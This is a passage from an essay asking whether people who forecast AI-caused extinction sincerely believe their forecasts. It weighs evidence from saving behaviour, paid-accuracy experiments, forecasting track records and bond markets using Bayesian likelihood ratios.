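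Russett and Slemrod then examined telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, more likely to be drawing down their savings, and less likely to plan to save more. This held after the researchers allowed for many differences in people's circumstances and psychology, which makes it the best evidence of the group. It is still a correlation, though, because someone with a bleak outlook might both expect war and see little point in saving, and allowing for a few psychological traits may not rule that out.

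Expecting a world war is also different from expecting extinction. Slemrod reports that more than 60% of Americans expected such a war to be nuclear, and as many as 60% thought they would have a poor chance of surviving it. Some of the others may have expected to survive in a ruined country where bank deposits were worthless, which would be another reason to save less.

### Young people who expect to die early

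Many people misjudge how long they will live, so economists can test whether those who expect to die sooner save less. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed people of different ages about their chances of survival and compared the answers with official life tables. Young adults were too pessimistic and old people were too optimistic.

An earlier version of Heimer and colleagues' paper reported, for example, that a 28-year-old man in the United States had a 99.4% chance of living another five years but put it at 92.8%. His estimate implied an extra risk of death of about 1.4% a year. If that continued for ten years, the total would be about 13%, slightly more than an extinction forecast of 10%. A 68-year-old had a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 but put it at 82.4%. Heimer and colleagues think people give too much weight to the most striking causes of death at their age. For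 the young, these are probably causes such as accidents and violence rather than slow diseases.

In a standard model of lifetime spending, these mistaken beliefs about survival led the young to save 26% less than they would have with accurate beliefs, and led retired people to run down their savings 27% more slowly. These figures are simulated, but the model matched data on real spending much better with the mistaken beliefs than with accurate ones. In the survey, people with more distorted beliefs about survival also saved differently, as the model predicts.

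The 26% is of the same order as the 40% cut in saving that a 10% extinction forecast would justify (see the section on saving). This suggests that ordinary young people may already act on a risk of about that size. It also makes AI pessimists harder to identify by their savings, because a young researcher who saves little might fear AI or might, like many others of the same age, overestimate the risk of a car crash.

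Expecting to die young is different from expecting everyone to die. A father who expects to die at 40 has good reason to buy life insurance and leave money to his children, but neither would help them if humanity became extinct. For the same reason, the finances of people with a terminal diagnosis would be an imperfect guide to how a sincere pessimist behaves. These patients know roughly how long they will live, as Camping's followers thought they did, but many also face medical bills, lose their salaries and become too ill to travel.

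### Paying people for correct answers

Political scientists have used money to test whether people mean what they tell pollsters. American Democrats and Republicans often disagree about plain facts, such as whether inflation fell under Ronald Reagan. They might believe different things, or they might just be giving whichever answer makes their party look better.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested whether rewarding correct answers narrows the gap between the parties' answers to factual questions. In their first experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), everyone answered the same questions, but some people also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning. The raffle shrank the gap by about 55%.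 In a second experiment, paying for correct answers shrank it by about 60%.

Paying for correct answers has little effect on people who don't know the answer. Suppose a Democrat can earn $1 by correctly saying whether unemployment rose under a Republican president. If she is 90% sure that it fell, saying that it rose to support her party costs her 80 cents on average. If she is only 55% sure, it costs her 10 cents, which she may accept in order to criticize the other party. Bullock and his colleagues therefore also paid some people for admitting that they didn't know. With both payments, the partisan gap in answers was about 80% smaller than with neither.

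Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna got a similar result in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). When they asked people about the state of the economy, modest payments for accurate answers cut the partisan gap roughly in half.

On his blog Bet On It, Caplan welcomed Bullock's findings as support for his view in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* that voters are careless because they lose little by being wrong, though the effects were larger than even he expected. The interpretation on Marginal Revolution was that the partisans had not believed their answers in the first place. The payments alone can't show which reading is right, because someone paid for accuracy may admit what they knew all along or may think about the question properly for the first time.

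A later experiment by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar suggests the opposite. PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020) explains that participants could choose among five news sources while answering: one left-leaning, one right-leaning, one with specialist expertise and two mainstream. Payment narrowed the gap between the parties only slightly and had no effect on which sources people chose. Participants who were only cheering for their party should have switched to the specialist source once money was at stake, so most partisans seem to have sincerely trusted their own side's source over the others.

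Guessing may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. Many people who don't know the answer to a factual question about politics choose the one that suits their party because it seems likelier to them. These guesses are neither firm beliefs nor lies, and small changes in how researchers word the question or reward answers could affect how often people make them. Some people who give a probability that AI will cause human extinction may also be guessing, using a figure they picked up from colleagues and would drop if being wrong had any consequences for them.

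Researchers can't pay forecasters for being right about extinction, but they could pay for accurate predictions about AI progress over the next year or two. If forecasters gave much longer timelines when paid for accuracy, exaggeration would be a likely explanation. If their answers stayed the same, they would probably be sincere about the near future, though they could still be exaggerating the chance of extinction.

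### When belief moves money

Belief affected financial choices most clearly among Camping's followers. They were close to certain, their date was a few weeks away, and a researcher offered them a simple choice with an obvious answer for a believer. Vanguard's investors had to notice that their portfolio no longer fitted their forecast, work out a better one and place the orders themselves, and most of them did little. They responded more strongly when they were already moving money for another reason.

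Most AGI forecasters are more like the investors. Their probabilities are usually well below certainty, their dates are vague, and nobody offers them a simple choice between $5 now and $500 later. They have to take the initiative to spend more now, buy puts or change a pension. Many forecasters are confident and well informed about AI, which would put them closer to the most responsive investors, but they may not pay the same attention to their own accounts.

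The Vanguard results allow a rough guess at what sincere forecasters would do if they were no better than investors at acting on their beliefs. The average client, after correction for random errors, responded about 19% as much as the theory predicts with a risk aversion of 4. The most engaged group responded about 57% as much. The table applies these fractions to the extra amount the 40-year-old in the section on saving should spend in the first year.

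| Chance of extinction within ten years | Extra spending under the full plan | If she responds like the most engaged investors | If she responds like the average investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8,000 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| 39% | $42,000 | $24,000 | $7,900 |
| 50% | $60,000 | $34,000 | $11,000 |

In the last column, a woman who sincerely believes humanity has an even chance of surviving the decade still saves almost $9,000 of her $100,000 salary. An economist who saw her pension statement would probably think she didn't believe her forecast. The calculation applies a fraction from one kind of decision to another, and people may respond more strongly to the prospect of death than to a few points of return. The nuclear surveys provide some evidence of that, although their largest estimate is hard to believe.

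Some forecasters are in a position more like that of Camping's followers. Colbourn thought doom was very likely and close when he made his bet with Grilo. The professor Bloom met was even more certain, but as far as anyone knows, no one offered him a similar bet. Offering him $100 now or $1,000 in ten years would have been a better test than asking about his savings, as Bloom did, because someone 99% sure of doom should take the $100.

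A larger study could add a question about AGI to a survey like Vanguard's and follow the same people's accounts for several years. It would need separate questions about extinction, a boom and job loss. The most useful data would come from moments when people have to make a choice anyway, such as when they start a new job, receive a bonus or get an offer for their shares in an AI company.

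## How much weight behaviour deserves against a stated probability

Until someone runs such a study, an observer who sees a forecaster's ordinary pension has to estimate how many sincere forecasters would have one and how many insincere forecasters would. Dividing one estimate by the other gives a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives

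odds of sincerity afterwards = odds of sincerity beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a forecaster is sincere, and thinks that 80% of sincere forecasters and 95% of insincere ones make no unusual financial move. Among 100 forecasters of each kind, 175 make no such move, and 80 of those are sincere. Seeing no unusual move lowers the observer's estimate that the forecaster is sincere from 50% to 80/175, or about 46%. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

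The other 20 sincere and 5 insincere forecasters make a costly move, such as spending most of their savings. The likelihood ratio for a costly move is 0.20/0.05 = 4, which raises the chance that a forecaster is sincere to 80%. A costly move is much stronger evidence than its absence, but only one forecaster in eight makes one.

An observer's prior view of whether a forecaster believes their own forecast usually matters more than the forecaster's failure to make the expected financial move. Seeing no move, an observer who was 80% confident in the forecaster's belief would drop to 77%, and one who was 20% confident would drop to 17%.

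### Findings that would change the estimates

Nobody has measured these percentages for AGI forecasters, but writing them down helps people who disagree about the conclusion find which number they disagree about. A reader who agrees with Caplan that sincere pessimists would obviously borrow might think that only 30% of them make no unusual financial move. The chance of sincerity would then fall to 24%.

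The table gives other illustrative cases, all starting from even odds.

| What the observer learns | Sincere forecasters who would do this | Insincere forecasters who would do this | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual move, and sincere forecasters turn out to be as slow to act as Vanguard's investors | 92% | 95% | 49% |
| No unusual move, even after a large bonus | 60% | 95% | 39% |
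| A costly move that also brought praise and a better job | 20% | 15% | 57% |
| A refusal that risks most of a family's wealth, like Kokotajlo's | 4% | 0.2% | 95% |
| A private choice of $1,000 in ten years over $100 now, after forecasting a 99% chance of extinction by then | 10% | 90% | 10% |

An ordinary pension, an ordinary mortgage and no puts should together lower the chance of sincerity only to about 46%, because someone who never looks at their finances will probably have all three. Applying the ratio of 0.84 three times would give 37%, which would be right only if the three facts were independent among people of equal sincerity.

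### 90% by 2030 and 10% by 2040

The size and date of the forecast can matter more than anything in the table. The 40-year-old from the section on saving earns $100,000 and would spend $80,000 a year if she had no fear of extinction. Her best plan is to spend about $83,000 in the first year if she puts the chance of extinction at 10% by the end of 2040, with no danger afterwards, and about $195,000 if she puts it at 90% by the end of 2030.

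Suppose she responds only as strongly as the average Vanguard investor. The 10% forecast would add about $600 to her spending, which nobody would notice. The 90% forecast would add about $22,000, enough to stop her saving altogether. An observer might therefore expect 94% of sincere people with the 10% forecast to make no unusual move, but only 40% of those with the 90% forecast. If 95% of insincere people make no unusual move in either case, seeing an ordinary pension leaves a 50% chance of sincerity almost unchanged for the 10% forecast and lowers it to 30% for the 90% forecast.

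These figures are for forecasts of extinction, not for a forecast of AGI that leaves people alive but out of work.

The result also depends on what an insincere forecaster really believes. Someone who says 90% but privately thinks 2% has no reason to change their finances, while someone who privately thinks 60% should stop saving, so their bank statements would look much like those of a person who really thought 90%.

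### From sincerity to truth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within ten years, and then hears a researcher predict it. The reader considers a sincere researcher twice as likely to make this prediction if it is true as if it is false, so a sincere prediction would raise the reader's estimate to 33%. An insincere researcher would say the same thing whether or not it is true, so the estimate would stay at 20%.

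| Chance that the researcher is sincere | Reader's credence in AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 46% | 26.1% |
| 50% | 26.7% |
| 80% | 30.7% |

Learning that the researcher has an ordinary pension lowers the reader's credence in AGI by about half a percentage point. Even proof that the researcher was insincere would only return the reader to 20%, their credence before hearing the prediction, since it would justify ignoring the prediction but not believing the opposite.

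Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, reaches a similar conclusion about hypocrisy in general (*tu quoque* is Latin for "you too"). In one of his examples, a father who smokes tells his son that smoking is unhealthy and addictive, and the son answers that he has no right to lecture. The father's habit doesn't make cigarettes safer, but Aikin argues that inconsistency can be relevant because it can cast doubt on a speaker's sincerity or competence, or on whether anyone could follow their advice.

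Inconsistency is evidence of insincerity only under certain conditions:

- It must be a habit. A vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs at a famous barbecue can still think that eating meat is wrong.
- The circumstances must be similar. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 and stays up later himself has no double standard, because adults need less sleep.
- The words and the conduct must be close in time. An atheist who served as an altar boy 30 years ago has simply changed his mind.

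A pension that a forecaster opened long before worrying about AI fails the last condition, unless the forecaster has chosen to keep adding to it. Two forecasters who both put the chance of extinction at 50% may also be in very different circumstances if one has three children and the other has none.

Aikin thinks doubts about a speaker can extend to the speaker's arguments. An insincere person may present evidence selectively or leave out standard objections, and listeners who don't know the field may not notice. The public therefore has good reason to be more careful with an insincere forecaster's technical case, but the insincerity matters much less to a machine-learning researcher who can check the case herself.

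Hypocrisy can also suggest that advice is impractical. Critics of Al Gore point out that he campaigns against global warming but travels by plane. Aikin replies with what he calls "tu quoque judo". He argues that if a motivated and wealthy man can't avoid flying, this supports Gore's complaint that governments and industry have provided too few alternatives. Aikin compares the situation to a train robbery, in which a passenger can say that everyone should rush the robber together without being a hypocrite for refusing to do it alone.

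An AI developer who wants every company to slow down, but keeps building because the others do, could make the same defence. The defence is less convincing from the head of a leading company, whose decision might influence competitors and who profits from continuing.

People who defend the forecasters often ask whether those who feared nuclear war but saved as usual were hypocrites, or were wrong to worry. People's savings had no effect on how dangerous the missiles were, so this is a good reply to doubts about whether the forecasts are true. It is a weaker reply to doubts about the forecasters' sincerity, since some studies found that people who feared nuclear war saved less. Chow and colleagues think those studies have severe limitations and prefer evidence about individual risks of death. In Malawi, for example, a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy and led people to save more. People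 who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

Sincere people can also be badly calibrated. During the Cold War, many of the people who told Gallup that a world war was at least 50% likely within ten years were probably sincere but too pessimistic. If the chance had been 50% in each decade, the chance of getting through four decades without a world war would have been about 6%.

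### Sceptics, executives and short sellers

If pessimists must prove their beliefs with money, so must people who say AI is overrated. Someone who thinks AGI is 50 years away has no obvious trade, because AI companies could still be worth their present price. But someone who predicts that AI shares will halve within two years does have one. Yglesias is right that, in financial terms, this person is the real opponent of those who fear AI.

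The market test suits a sceptic who publicly predicts a crash in AI shares better than it suits someone who fears extinction. After an ordinary crash, the sceptic will be alive to collect, and money will be worth at least as much as before. The sceptic can also act on the prediction without shorting anything. An index fund that tracks large American companies holds a lot of AI shares, and anyone with a retirement account can usually move money from such a fund into bonds. A sceptic who leaves everything in the index fund therefore needs a better explanation than most pessimists do.

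Uncertain timing is a reasonable excuse for not shorting, since a bubble can grow for years before it bursts. Cowen would probably accept it. On Marginal Revolution, he recalls the trader Victor Niederhoffer's view that investors should never be net short, meaning that they should never bet more on falling prices than on rising ones, and says his own view is "not so different". This fits his challenge to pessimists, which is to add puts to a portfolio that would still gain from a boom.

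Some investors bet against AI companies. In 2026, the investor Tunguz reported that short sellers had borrowed and sold a median of 16.8% of the tradable shares in AI cloud companies, which rent out data centres full of specialised chips. The number of these companies' shares sold short had grown by 60% in a year. Some people short a company's shares to protect other investments, such as its bonds, so the 16.8% figure does not measure how many investors doubt AI.

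Tunguz names two prominent investors with heavy short trades on AI, Michael Burry and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner became known in 2024 for arguing that AGI could arrive by 2027. An investor who expects AGI soon might still bet against particular AI companies, perhaps because they carry too much debt or because competitors will take most of the profit. A short position, like a long one, can therefore mislead an observer who doesn't know the reason for it.

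Executives at AI companies have most of their wealth in AI, but this is weak evidence of what they believe. They usually receive shares as pay and often can't sell them freely. If 95% of sincere executives and 95% of insincere ones keep their shares, the likelihood ratio is 1, so keeping shares is no evidence of sincerity. Buying more shares with cash from elsewhere is better evidence that an executive expects high profits, though not that they expect AGI.

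AI executives also gain if people believe their forecasts. Suppose an executive owns $500 million in shares, and a speech predicting AGI within three years raises the price by 1%. The executive gains $5 million on paper whether or not the prediction is sincere. Investors in AI companies have the same incentive, while a short seller who publishes a warning about a bubble gains if prices fall. Listeners should discount all of these statements for the same reason.

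It is harder to know how much to discount an executive's warning that AI might kill everyone, because that depends on what effect the executive expected it to have. The warning could lead to regulation that costs the company money, which would make it better evidence of sincerity, but it could also impress investors with how powerful the product is.

### Track records and predictions along the way

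A forecaster's past predictions are usually easier to find than their financial records, and those predictions bear directly on accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on 169 people who made predictions in 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

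Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

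Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. The Olympiad result alone supports that picture over the other group's nearly as strongly as the costly move in the opening example supported sincerity. Multiplying all four gives about 65, but this greatly exaggerates the evidence, because a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains much of all four results.

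The tournament is less useful for judging forecasts of extinction. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than extending existing trends. Participants who made better short-term predictions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. A good record of forecasting exam scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about whether AI will kill everyone.

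The research group Epoch AI surveyed 421 people who made predictions about AI for 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The respondents' median prediction for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so one year of results did little to settle whose timeline was better.

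Scored predictions can also discourage exaggeration. A common penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If a forecaster's credence is p and they state q, their expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Under the Brier score, someone who thinks an event is 20% likely expects a penalty of 0.16 if they say 20%, and double that if they exaggerate to 60%. Scoring forecasts this way, unlike buying a put, requires no savings or brokerage account. It works only if the forecaster cares about the score and people will be alive to settle the question.

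Forecasters can make their timelines testable by naming events that should happen on the way to AGI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues did this in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened, and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. Readers can use this error to correct the timeline, which they could not do using Kokotajlo's shares in OpenAI.

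The reasons behind a forecast deserve even more weight when a reader can check them. An argument that computing power will keep growing depends on chips, electricity and investment, which a reader can study without knowing anything about the forecaster's finances. It is also useful evidence when forecasters say in advance which results would count against their argument, because this suggests they treat the claim as a prediction that could fail.

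### The market's forecast

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, apply the challengers' reasoning to the whole market instead of to individuals. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg

In the formula r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, partly because they might die, σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending, and g is expected economic growth. Fear of extinction raises ρ and hopes of a boom raise g, so either should push up interest rates. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year American government debt was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect such powerful AI for decades or were making an enormous mistake.

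Later work makes low rates harder to interpret. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. This can happen if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

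*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies American bond yields around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. The falls were concentrated around releases when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier. On the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised yields, unless it made investors less hopeful about growth or less afraid of a catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't establish what investors expect it to do.

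Interest rates are evidence about whether a forecast is accurate, not about whether a particular person believes it. Bond prices reflect trades by a vast number of investors, so they don't show what Soares or Hubinger believes. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 when markets don't expect it may be wrong, but can easily be sincere. Their sincerity comes into question only if they say the market is badly mistaken, could afford to trade on that view, and choose not to.

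### What a fair test would ask

A fair test of one person's sincerity would start by establishing what they forecast. "AI doom by 2030" could mean extinction, a disaster that most people survive, or AGI without any disaster. The observer needs to know the probability, the date, and what the forecaster expects if that date passes safely.

The next step is to work out what the forecast implies for that person's finances. This depends on whether they have children, expect to lose their job, or would rather give money away than spend it. It is best to do this before looking at what they have done, because an observer who already knows they have a pension will be tempted to decide that a sincere person wouldn't have one. It is also useful to compare them with someone who has a similar income and family but doesn't fear AI.

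The observer should then find out which options the person had, such as savings they could withdraw, loans they could get, shares they could sell and contributions they could stop.

Suppose a tenured professor with no children says there is a 90% chance of extinction by the end of 2030, and then raises his pension contributions. An observer might expect 5% of sincere people in his position to do this, and 20% of insincere ones. If the observer first thought there was a 50% chance that he was sincere, that chance falls to 20%. But suppose he explains that his university has just begun to match contributions dollar for dollar, and that he can withdraw the money early for a small penalty. Most people would then contribute more whatever they believed, perhaps 60% of the sincere and 65% of the insincere, so the chance that he is sincere falls only from 50% to 48%.
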